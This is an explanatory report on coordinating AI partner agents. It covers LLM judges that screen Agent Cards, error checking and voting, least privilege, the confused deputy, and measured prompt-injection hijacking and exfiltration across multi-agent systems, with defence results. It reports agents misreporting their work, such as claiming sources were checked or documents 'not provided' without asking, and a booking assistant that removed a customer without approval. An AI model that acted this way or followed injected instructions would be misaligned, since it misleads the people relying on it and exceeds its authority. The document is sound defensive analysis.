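Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as judges. They took 60 benign cards from the web and made ten altered versions of each, one for every kind of manipulation. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the originals. They also tested the judges on 260 manipulated cards that a model wrote from scratch and on the 310 real cards. In the last two columns of the table, a card counts as untrustworthy if the human labellers called it suspicious or malicious.

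| Judge | Planted attacks caught | Attacks in model-written cards caught | Untrustworthy real cards caught | Benign real cards flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 86.5% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 81.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3% | 73.8% | 85.7% | 17.0% |
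| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 63.5% | 96.4% | 44.0% |
| Phi-4 | 56.8% | 42.7% | 100% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

With the same instructions, the share of attacks caught in the model-written cards ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, depending on the judge. Phi-4 caught every untrustworthy real card, but only by flagging nearly half of the benign ones too. Most judges had difficulty catching exaggerated claims of quality. In the model-written cards, GPT-5.5 caught 86% of these claims and Phi-4 caught 17%.

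All these results are for the judge alone. Adding the fixed rules might catch more attacks, but it might also produce more false alarms, and the experiments didn't measure either effect.

The false-alarm figures are also inconsistent between experiments. The 60 originals were a random sample of the benign cards, so each judge should have flagged a similar share of both sets. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 15% of the sample and 45.7% of the full set, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5% and 25.9%. Gaps that large are very unlikely to arise by chance, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way. The full-set results are safer to rely on.

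### What a flag is worth

Even a good judge can be wrong about most of the cards it flags if malicious cards are rare. Suppose 1 card in 310 is malicious and a judge performs as well as GPT-5.5 did on planted attacks. Per 310 cards, it flags on average 0.97 malicious cards and 5.3 others (1.7% of 309). Only about 16% of the flagged cards, or 0.97 / (0.97 + 5.3), are malicious.

If the coordinator's goal is to avoid all 28 untrustworthy cards, the same judge flags 27.2 of them and 4.8 of the 282 benign ones, so about 85% of its flags are correct.

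Both calculations apply laboratory rates to the field. The 1.7% comes from one card out of 60, so the true rate could be as high as 9%. Among the real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 untrustworthy cards and 14 benign ones, so 64% of its flags were correct.

The harm from false alarms depends on who does the screening. If the assistant has 20 honest translators on its shortlist, a 5% false-alarm rate removes one on average, and the other 19 can do the job. Losing River Archive would be worse if no other agent had Brazilian flood records, so the company might have a person review its card instead. A registry that screened 10,000 honest agents at the same rate would wrongly flag 500, and their owners could lose much of their business.

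Attackers can also adapt by running a card through a similar judge before publishing it and rewriting it if it fails. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave attackers who change their cards over time to future work, so the 97.0% is probably optimistic for a determined attacker.

### Approved lists and plainer cards

The assistant could choose only from a vetted pool of approved agents instead of screening every card it finds. An unapproved agent then couldn't win work just by writing a persuasive card. Keeping bad agents out is also easier than dealing with them later. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) argues that monitoring can't fully repair a network that has admitted an illegitimate agent, because the agent has already influenced searches and reputations.

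The list may not include anyone with Brazilian flood records, and it fails if an attacker hijacks an approved owner. An operator can reduce the risk of hijacking by approving an exact copy of the card and reviewing any change to it.

The reliability of an approved list also depends on how well its entries are vetted. Saha and colleagues tested their own copy of the screening process used by ClawHub, a public registry of skills. When they wrote malicious instructions directly into 94 skill files, the process flagged every one, but about a third received only a "suspicious" verdict, which doesn't block publication. When they disguised the instructions, between 36.5% and 100% avoided being blocked, depending on the method.

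The assistant could also hide promotional text from the model that makes the choice by reducing each card to a few fixed entries, such as the region covered, the first year of records, the file format and the price. Descriptions would then have the same length and tone, which should remove most of the effects in the flight-booking experiment. Qiao and colleagues suggest standard card formats for this reason, along with a vetted registry, but they tested neither.

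Some program has to extract those entries from the owner's free text. If it is a language model, prompt injection can affect it too. The assistant can limit the damage by giving that model no tools and accepting only certain kinds of answer, such as a year or a price, which can't carry an instruction to the chooser. But the assistant would then lose useful details that don't fit the entries, such as a warning that the archive leaves out flash floods.

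The table compares the three defences. Only the screening column is based on measurements of Agent Cards, and the rest is reasoning from how each defence works.

| Problem | Screening the card | Approved list | Fixed entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | A good judge catches most | Keeps out unknown owners | Removes most |
| Flattering wording | Results vary widely between judges | Limits it to approved agents | Removes it |
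| False claims about ability | Catches only those that look wrong | Catches them if the operator tests the agent | Leaves them in |
| Hijacked honest owner | Works as on any other card | Fails unless the operator reviews changes | Works as on any other card |
| Main cost | False alarms, and about 1 to 17 seconds per card | Fewer candidates | Lost detail |

The assistant can combine screening with fixed entries with little extra work, since both use cards it has already fetched. False claims would still get through. "Records since 1980" is a plain factual statement that fits into a fixed entry and contains nothing for a judge to flag. The assistant has to test River Archive with a probe to find out whether the claim is true.

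## Checking a partner's work and recovering from failure

A probe shows how an agent did on a trial task. When the real results come back, the company's assistant still has to decide whether to accept each one, and what to do about any it rejects.

### How errors compound

The supplier review has four subtasks, and its conclusion is sound only if all four are right. If each is right 95% of the time, the whole review is right 81.5% of the time (0.95⁴).

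Suppose the assistant checks every result, catches 80% of errors, never rejects good work, and allows one retry after a rejection. Each subtask then succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 98.8% of the time, and the whole review succeeds 95.3% of the time.

Even unlimited retries would raise the figure only to 95.9%, because the check missed most of the remaining errors. A check that caught 95% of errors would raise it to 98.1% with a single retry.

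These figures assume that errors in different subtasks are independent, and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The first assumption is fairly harmless. Without any checks, 95% of reviews would succeed if the four subtasks always failed in the same reviews, and 80% would if no review had more than one failed subtask. The second assumption matters more, since a partner that misread the request may well misread it again. If every retry repeated the original mistake, the success rate would stay at 81.5%.

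### How honest partners fail

| Failure | Example | What the assistant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Misread brief | The flood agent searches the municipality instead of the site | A complete-looking table |
| Missing context | The calculator agent doesn't know that the company counts leases as debt | A plausible ratio that is too low |
| Silent partial result | The request starts in 1980 and the archive in 2000 | A shorter table with no warning |
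| Changed interface | The translator's owner changes the file format | An error message or an empty column |

Only the last of these is likely to produce an error message. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible answer that turned out to be unusable when someone read it closely.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had private files and tools, and could reach the others only by message. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failures it found weren't limited to older systems.

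Coordinators often changed the task as they passed it on, for example by dropping a price ceiling or a required approval. Some asked partners to analyse files that only the coordinator had. A few partners pointed this out, but others guessed at the contents and answered anyway. One agent said it had no web access because its browser was off, although it could have fetched pages another way. Coordinators also reported documents as "not provided" when they had never contacted the partner that held them.

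### How common each kind of failure is

The best-known count is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. It covers 1,642 records of runs from seven agent frameworks and sorts the failures into 14 kinds, in three groups:

- **System design, 44.2%.** For example, an agent departs from the task or the role that its instructions gave it.
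- **Misalignment between agents, 32.3%.** One agent withholds information, or ignores what another has told it.
- **Task verification, 23.5%.** The team stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

An earlier version, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes, put the shares at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. The order is the same, but the percentages clearly depend on which runs are included. They are shares of failures, so they don't show how often teams fail. The runs used models such as GPT-4o, and each team had a single developer, so the mix of failures could be quite different in an open pool. Shekkizhar and colleagues cover agents with separate owners, but they make claims only about which failures occur, not how often.

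Cemri and colleagues found that many checks in the multi-agent systems they studied were superficial. In one of their tests, adding a step that checked the result against the overall goal raised task success by 15.6%.

### Tracing a failure to the agent that caused it

If the review reaches the wrong conclusion, the assistant must identify which partner was responsible, or it will lower the wrong partner's score. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. That step may come long before the visible symptom.

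Suppose the translator leaves out the footnote about leases. The calculator agent calculates correctly from incomplete figures, so the recommendation is too favourable. The translator made the decisive error, although the first wrong number came from the calculator. If the assistant had asked for only the balance sheet, the decisive error would be the assistant's.

Researchers score failure attribution methods on whether they name the right agent and step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier, because an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can pick the wrong step but still blame the right agent. According to *FALAT* (2026), a common benchmark called Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, and people have labelled the agent and step at fault in each run. Automated judgements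 of blame are unstable. In *MAESTRO*, models that had both the team's answer and the correct one still disagreed about what had gone wrong.

Who&When also gives each method the full record of the run. An A2A coordinator has no record of its partners' steps, so it can only blame a partner as a whole, and only if it has kept the messages it sent and received. With those messages, it can apply the definition directly by giving the calculator agent a corrected translation and checking whether the ratio is correct.

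### What each kind of check can catch

| Check | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules | A program looks for required fields, units and date ranges | Empty columns, missing years | Wrong values in the right format |
| Tests that run | A program repeats a calculation or executes the partner's code | Arithmetic mistakes, broken code | Wrong inputs, and cases without a test |
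| Source checks | The coordinator opens the document that the partner cites | Invented or misquoted facts | Facts that the partner left out |
| A second model as judge | Another model reads the request and the result | Misread briefs, contradictions | Plausible mistakes, especially ones it would make itself |
| Human review | A person reads the result | Results that don't serve the purpose | Details, if the person is in a hurry |

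Format rules take little effort to apply and catch more errors than one might expect. *MASLab* (2025), which reimplements many agent teams in one codebase, found that when a team called AgentVerse ran on a small model, format errors caused 53% of its failures on a set of general questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. Stronger models probably make fewer such errors. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed rules at every hand-off, including one that compares names and other details before and after. Such a rule could detect that "the site" had become "the municipality".

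Agents can't be relied on to check sources on their own initiative. In 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One coordinator reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. The researchers relied partly on automated tagging, which may have missed some cases, but such checks would still be very rare if it had missed a few. Checks took place only where the surrounding system enforced them.

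An agent can notice a problem and still fail to act on it. One shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim to be out of stock contradicted the warehouse list, but gave up on the purchase anyway. A coordinator should therefore run its checks in ordinary code that blocks any result that fails, so the model can't proceed despite the failure.

A second model used as a judge may be overconfident, as the reviewing agents were in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. It does better when it can compare the partner's work with something definite, such as the original request or the text of the filings.

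A review can be unsound even when each part passes its own check. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues for keeping human judgement in autonomous systems, points out that parts can interact badly even when each works as designed. For example, the flood records might use the plant's old address and the filings its new one, with no error in either, and only someone who reads them together would notice the mismatch.

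### Why some results are cheap to check

A debt ratio takes seconds to recalculate once the figures are known. A misread digit on a balance sheet is also usually easy to detect, because total assets will no longer equal liabilities plus equity. Checking a whole translation, however, takes about as much work as translating the filings again, because a second translator would have to read every sentence.

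Checking that a partner's answer is complete often takes more work than checking that what it contains is correct. If the flood agent lists eight floods with a source for each, the assistant can check the list by opening eight documents. To confirm that there wasn't a ninth flood, it would have to search the archives itself.

The assistant can word its requests so that the results are easier to check. It can ask the translator for the page number of every figure, and the flood agent for a list of the years it searched. A gap from 1980 to 2000 would then show up in the format check.

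If 5% of results are wrong and a check catches 80% of those, it finds an error in 4% of cases. Ignoring the price of a retry, a $0.50 check pays for itself if an unnoticed error would cost more than $12.50. A second translation at $2 pays for itself if the error would cost more than $50, assuming it catches errors equally well. The company can use the same checks to decide whether to pay a partner that is paid only on success.

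### Giving one subtask to several partners

When a result is hard to check, the assistant can ask several partners and compare their answers. If three independent partners are each right 80% of the time, at least two are right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. With five partners, a majority is right 94.2% of the time. But if the partners always fail together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many partners the assistant asks.

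Comparing partners' answers also catches fewer errors when the partners make the same mistakes. If three partners make independent mistakes in a debt ratio, they will probably give three different numbers, so the assistant can see that something is wrong. If they share a misconception, they will give the same wrong number, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Language models often share misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On a typical question, the models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

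At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for the study's claim that the group "knows" the answer, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The vote gave weak and strong models equal weight, so a vote among the best three might have done better.

Two older studies found similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so on more than 99%. More accurate models shared more errors, so choosing more accurate partners may make their answers less independent. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on one of these they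 all chose the same wrong answer. Some of these shared failures may be due to faults in the answer key.

Three translators with different names may all run on the same model without the assistant knowing. For the flood search, the archives matter more than the models, because two agents that query the same archive will both miss whatever it lacks. Searching separate archives gives them different gaps, even if they share a model.

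The assistant should also collect all the partners' answers before any partner sees another's. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions between agents. Many of the failures began after the agents first saw each other's answers, and groups sometimes suppressed a correct minority view.

### When some partners are malicious

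Malicious partners fail deliberately, and several may coordinate their answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) tested how well a manager, its term for a coordinator, can combine answers under these conditions. The manager sent each subtask to a group of ten agents, which ran on a mix of six models. In one group, two of the ten were malicious. The 500 tasks came from education, finance, healthcare, law and news.

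They compared five existing ways of combining answers:

- The manager's model summarises all the answers.
- Each agent states its confidence, and the most confident answer wins.
- A trained program estimates the confidence instead.
- Several models score every answer, and the highest score wins.
- A detector discards answers that look like prompt injection, and the manager summarises the rest.

None of the five withstood the attacks. An attacker who knew the manager's method, its model and the honest answers succeeded in up to 100% of tasks. Even without any of this knowledge, an attacker spoiled 61% of the news tasks when the manager summarised.

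The rule that did hold is their own, SecMAS, which picks the answer that agrees best with most of the others:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector.
2. The manager sets *f*, the largest number of malicious partners it expects among the *m* that answer.
3. For each answer, it adds up the similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers closest to it.
4. The answer with the highest total wins.

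With ten answers and *f* = 2, each answer's total covers the six answers most similar to it. Suppose honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the malicious ones, and the two malicious answers are identical. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A malicious one scores 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, because only one other answer matches it. If six of the ten were malicious and identical, they would each score 5.4 and the honest ones would each score 3.9.

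Attacks on SecMAS succeeded in close to 0% of tasks, even when the attacker knew the rule, and the rate stayed very low when 30% of the agents were malicious. Without an attack, SecMAS did about as well as the other methods. It became vulnerable when the manager assumed there was one malicious agent but there were two. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest setting *f*, the assumed number of malicious agents, to *m*/2 − 1, or four out of ten.

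They also prove a guarantee, but it is so loose that the experiments are better evidence. With ten partners and *f* = 2, it allows the chosen answer to be about ten times as far from the correct one as the honest answers are. Even without an attack, the final answers in the experiments had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the reference, a distance of 0.2. If answers to subtasks were no closer, the guarantee would allow a distance of 2, the largest possible.

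The experiments also used false answers that were very different from the truth. Two reports that differ only in their debt ratio have very similar vectors, so SecMAS might not tell them apart. For a single number, the median is safer because it lies within the range of the honest answers if fewer than half the partners are malicious.

In an open pool, one owner can register any number of agents, so an honest majority isn't guaranteed. Hiring ten translators at $2 each would also cost $20 instead of $2, and ten owners would learn about the review. This method suits a vetted pool, or an important subtask that reveals little information.

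### Picking the best of several answers

The assistant can also have a judge choose the best answer instead of counting votes. If three independent partners are each right 80% of the time, at least one is right 99.2% of the time, so a perfect judge would do much better than a vote. But when the three disagree, the majority is right in 80% of cases, so a judge improves on the vote only if it picks correctly in more than 80% of those cases.

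*Parallelism Meets Adaptiveness* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. When a question was ambiguous, several agents answered it and an evaluator chose one answer. Half of an answer's score came from the share of its claims that the source text supported, and the rest from coherence and relevance.

| System | Correct answers to compliance questions | Time |
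|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | 74% | 134 seconds |
| Agents can reassign work and request revisions | 88% | 108 seconds |
| The same, with several answers to ambiguous questions | 94% | 115 seconds |

Letting agents send work back accounted for 14 points of the improvement, while choosing among several answers accounted for only 6. The test covered five filings, so the 6 points could easily be chance. The scoring rule also gives full marks for accuracy to an answer with one well-supported claim, however much it leaves out.

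### Retrying, replacing or giving up

| What happened | First response |
|---|---|
| The partner has asked a question | Answer it |
| The partner is silent past its deadline | Ask for its status once, then start a replacement |
| The result has the wrong format | Return it with the error message |
| The result answers a different question | Rewrite the request before trying anyone again |
| The result is wrong or incomplete | Replace the partner, unless it has a good record |

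Coordinators handle waiting badly. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, many coordinators submitted their final answer before partners had replied, and this was more common in larger teams. Others kept asking the same question after a partner had said the information was unavailable, and some teams never finished. The researchers write that current A2A systems can't distinguish a partner that is still working from a deadlock.

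The assistant can use the dependency graph to set a sensible deadline. The flood search has 5 minutes to spare, so the assistant can wait that long for the first flood agent, then hire a second without delaying the review.

Whether to retry or replace a partner depends on what the assistant knows about it. In the earlier example, 60% of flood agents were good and succeeded 90% of the time, and the rest succeeded 30% of the time. After one failure, an unfamiliar agent has an 18% chance of being good and a 41% chance of succeeding next time, while a new agent picked at random has a 66% chance of succeeding. A partner with nine successes in ten jobs still has an estimated 77% chance of succeeding after another failure, so it is worth retrying unless a retry won't fix the cause, such as a gap in its archive.

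Retries also need a limit. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents in working systems, including runaway loops and endless retries. Retries can multiply when partners delegate further. If three agents in a chain each try the next agent up to three times, the fourth may receive 27 requests. *Maat* includes a circuit breaker, a program that cuts off an agent once it appears to be failing.

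If no partner succeeds, the assistant can do the translation itself, but it cannot supply the flood records. It can still finish the review and state the gap, for example "flood records cover 2000 onwards; two agents had nothing earlier". This is more useful than "not provided" because the reader learns what the assistant tried.

Asking a person makes sense when the expected harm of a mistake exceeds the cost of that person's time. Suppose an analyst charges $30 for a review and always finds the right answer. If the assistant's conclusion has a 4.7% chance of being wrong, as in the checked review above, the analyst's review is worth paying for when a mistake would cost more than about $640. If two flood agents, each right 80% of the time, return different records, each record has a 56% chance of being wrong, and the threshold drops to about $54. A disagreement the assistant can't resolve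 is therefore a good reason to stop and ask the analyst, who should see both answers and their sources.

The assistant should also stop before retrying anything that changes the outside world. Repeating a flood search does no harm, but if a partner places an order and the confirmation gets lost, a retry may buy the goods twice.

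## Limiting what a partner can see and do

A partner agent can complete its subtask perfectly and still misuse information from the brief or hide a prompt injection in its answer. If a company's assistant gives a translation agent access to the company's document store, the translation agent can use that access for purposes other than translation.

Checking the translation for accuracy would reveal little of this, so the assistant has to set limits before the work starts. The usual rule is least privilege, which gives an agent only the data and permissions its subtask needs.

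### Sending only what the subtask needs

The most reliable safeguard is to give each partner only the information its subtask requires, because a partner can't leak what it never received. The flood agent needs coordinates and dates, but not the supplier's name or the reason for the search. The translator needs the filings, but not the company's question about them. The calculator agent can work from a list of unlabeled figures.

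The main drawback of limiting what a partner can see is a higher risk of mistakes, because the partner may lack context it needs. An assistant should still tell a calculator agent, for example, that leases count as debt, but it can leave out the reason for the calculation.

Even a short brief reveals which plant the assistant is interested in, because it includes the plant's coordinates. The assistant could hide the plant among four others, which would cut the owner's chance of guessing the right one to 20% but make the search up to five times as expensive. It would have to use the same four every time, because if it chose new ones for next year's search, only the real plant would appear in both requests.

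Splitting the work between partners also hides less than it seems to, because one owner may run both the flood agent and the translator. That owner would learn the site from the first and the supplier from the second.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest running sensitive subtasks in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer that its owner can't look into. Before sending any data, the assistant could confirm remotely that the agreed program was running there. But someone would first have to check that the program itself didn't send out copies of the data, and A2A partners normally don't reveal how they work.

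### A read-only pass that expires

Suppose some of the filings are unpublished and sit in the company's document store. The assistant could give the translator a digital pass that opens three files for reading only and expires after 20 minutes. The translator then couldn't change the files, look through other folders or use the pass again later. A thief who stole the pass could use it for at most 20 minutes, whereas a pass valid for a year could be misused for up to a year.

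Tomašev and colleagues recommend these short-lived permissions for high-stakes work, and standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns against checking permissions only once. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a component of a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on its permissions from start-up, so the attacker can reach customers' accounts.

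Short-lived passes take work to set up, and a job that overruns will fail unless the partner can get a new one. It can also be hard to know in advance what access a partner will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, lists this as an open question for agents whose actions are hard to predict. The access needed is easy to work out for "translate these three files" and much harder for "find out whether this supplier is sound", which is another reason to keep subtasks narrow.

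The translator can save all three files in the 20 minutes before its pass expires, so the pass protects those files little better than sending copies would. It mainly protects everything else in the store.

### The confused deputy

A non-malicious program can also misuse its permissions if someone leads it to. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

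Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose the file where it wrote debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write to files in a system folder because it recorded usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, chose it as the file for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

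Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the system's operators, with no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's solution is a capability, an object that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging notes. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the trick would fail. Hardy worked for a company with a capability-based operating system, but his argument holds regardless.

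The assistant is in a similar position to the compiler because it has the company's permission to read contracts and send email, but also works with text from outside. Suppose a translation includes a request to email the draft review to an auditor for confirmation. The assistant can open the review and might send it, even though the translator's owner has no access to it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a more damaging case, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

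Capabilities alone are a weaker protection for a language model than for a compiler, because the compiler's code determines which capability it uses for each file, while a model chooses during the task. If the model that reads the translation can also send email, an instruction hidden in the translation may cause it to do so. It is safer to have a model without email access read the translation.

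### Why permissions should shrink at each hand-off

The translator may hire another agent to read tables in scanned pages, and that agent needs some access too. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent pass on only the part of its permissions that the next subtask requires. If *P* stands for an agent's set of permissions, then

*P*(table reader) ⊆ *P*(translator) ⊆ *P*(assistant),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". No pass should outlast the one it came from.

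Suppose the company's supplier folder holds 40 files, the translator needs three of them, and the table reader needs one. Suppose also that each partner has a 2% chance of leaking everything it can read. If both had the assistant's full access, the expected loss would be 0.02 × 40 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.6 files. With shrinking permissions, it is 0.02 × 3 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.08 files, a twentieth as much. Full access would also let a stranger's agent act with the assistant's authority, which could create another confused deputy.

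The company can add further limits. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions that allow a fixed number of hand-offs, that need approval from several parties, or that apply only under certain conditions, such as when the data stays in the European Union. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent may be competent to use a permission without being able to judge who else should have it. In that case, an outside verifier could review the hand-off. If an agent starts to behave suspiciously, the system should cancel its pass and every pass that came from it.

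All these rules control access to the company's systems. If the translator sends the table reader a copy of a filing, the table reader gets no pass, so there is nothing to cancel.

### Treating the answer as data

Fixed entries can protect the assistant from a partner's answers as well as from Agent Cards, but they lose detail in both cases. The assistant can ask for the flood records as a table with a date, a water level and a source for each flood, and a program can reject any date or level in the wrong format. The sources need more care, because when the assistant opens one to check a flood, it reads more text that the flood agent selected.

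A translation is free text, so it doesn't fit into such a table. A separate model with no tools and no knowledge of the review could read it and return only the figures for the debt calculation. A hidden instruction might corrupt the figures, but it couldn't make that model send an email or reveal the review. This takes an extra model call. If the recommendation has to quote the filings, a program can copy the passage straight into the report without showing it to the assistant's model.

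### How harmful instructions spread between agents

An agent that accepts a harmful instruction can pass it on in its messages, and other agents may follow it because they trust the sender. *ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks succeed in six widely used multi-agent systems: MetaGPT, AutoGen, CAMEL, AgentVerse, Self Consistency and LLM Debate. Its 1,356 test cases combined ordinary tasks with 28 attacks, and each case had a single malicious agent or point of entry. The attacks were designed to spoil the system's work (disruption), extract confidential information (exfiltration) or make the system do something its user hadn't asked for (hijacking).

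The table gives the range of success rates across the systems with GPT-4o-mini as the model. It leaves out CAMEL for the reason given below and includes MetaGPT only in the programming row.

| Tasks | Hijacking | Disruption | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 48–100% | 46–91% | 78–80% |
| Mathematics | 17–28% | 53–75% | 41–57% |
| Science | 17–50% | 11–43% | 11–41% |
| Medicine | 15–47% | 16–49% | 17–38% |

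CAMEL had the lowest rates of hijacking and exfiltration in all four fields. But it solved only 14% of the programming tasks and 7% of the medical ones even without an attack. An and colleagues conclude that it often failed to carry out the harmful instructions rather than resisting them.

Programming was the most vulnerable field, probably because harmful instructions are easy to hide in long, complex code. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Of the three models tested, GPT-4o-mini resisted attacks better than the larger GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

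These rates don't show how often attacks would succeed in an open pool. An and colleagues refined the attacks by testing variations against several systems and keeping the most effective ones, which gives the attacker a lot of practice. The models are also old, and the agents in each system were designed to work together, so they had more reason to trust each other than unfamiliar agents would.

An and colleagues also tested defences on programming tasks. One marks the text that agents should treat as data, and another repeats the original task. After every step, their own defence, ACI-Sentinel, reduces what each agent holds to the information the task needs, which applies least privilege to text. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

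| System and attack | No defence | Marking data | Repeating the task | ACI-Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, hijacking | 93% | 96% | 80% | 8% |
| AutoGen, disruption | 96% | 97% | 79% | 83% |
| AutoGen, exfiltration | 54% | 44% | 60% | 0.2% |
| AgentVerse, hijacking | 50% | 50% | 33% | 12% |
| AgentVerse, disruption | 60% | 63% | 60% | 74% |
| AgentVerse, exfiltration | 62% | 60% | 58% | 9% |
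| MetaGPT, hijacking | 79% | 67% | 10% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, disruption | 80% | 82% | 0% | 7% |
| MetaGPT, exfiltration | 60% | 60% | 72% | 10% |

Marking text as data made little difference, so the assistant shouldn't rely on a label to keep its model from following instructions in a translation. Repeating the task completely stopped disruption in MetaGPT but made exfiltration more common in both MetaGPT and AutoGen. An and colleagues explain that exfiltration attacks hide the request for secrets inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforces both.

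ACI-Sentinel did best against hijacking and exfiltration, but disruption became more common in AgentVerse. When there was no attack, ACI-Sentinel also reduced the share of tasks that MetaGPT solved from 58% to 44%. Another defence, AGrail, cut hijacking in MetaGPT to 12%, but MetaGPT then solved only 7% of its ordinary tasks.

An and colleagues added these defences to existing systems without redesigning the systems. A design that gave secrets only to agents that need them would limit exfiltration even when an agent followed a harmful instruction.

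### Approval for acts that can't be undone

The assistant may be able to cancel an order or tell the supplier that the company is leaving. A person should approve such actions first, because no one can fully reverse them afterwards. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) describes how an AI assistant in an Australian gym-booking system removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and couldn't undo it.

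Asking a person to approve every request takes time. At one minute each, 200 requests a day would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If only five involve acts that can't be undone, the person could review just those for ten minutes each and finish in 50 minutes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them out of habit, and may then take the blame for decisions they didn't really control. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, official guidance from Singapore's IMDA, also accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale.

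A person deciding whether to approve an action relies on what the request shows. If a partner has misled the model, it might describe an email containing the draft review as a routine confirmation. A program should therefore show the actual recipient and attachments next to the model's explanation. The assistant should also ask before giving a new partner unpublished filings, because sharing confidential information can't be undone.

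### When a partner hires another partner

Suppose the table reader's owner sells a filing that came from the translator. The company has no agreement with that owner and may not know who it is. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the translator's owner be liable to the company for the whole job, then seek compensation from the table reader's owner. The company would have to find only one responsible party, but that party may be unable to pay, and in an open pool it may be anonymous.

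For longer chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. An agent's owner will probably charge for accepting the liability, and stopping delays the work. They haven't tested the idea.

A company may remain responsible even when it hires a partner agent. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework also covers organisations that use other companies' agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May 2026 revision added examples of how organisations manage third-party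 agents and multi-agent systems.

Assigning responsibility requires knowing who authorised what. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes one record that links an agent to a responsible person and another that gives the agent a temporary right. In its example, Alice owns an agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Similar records could show that the company let the translator read three files for 20 minutes. They couldn't show what the translator did with the contents. An owner's digital identity is also of little use in a dispute if nobody has checked who it belongs to.

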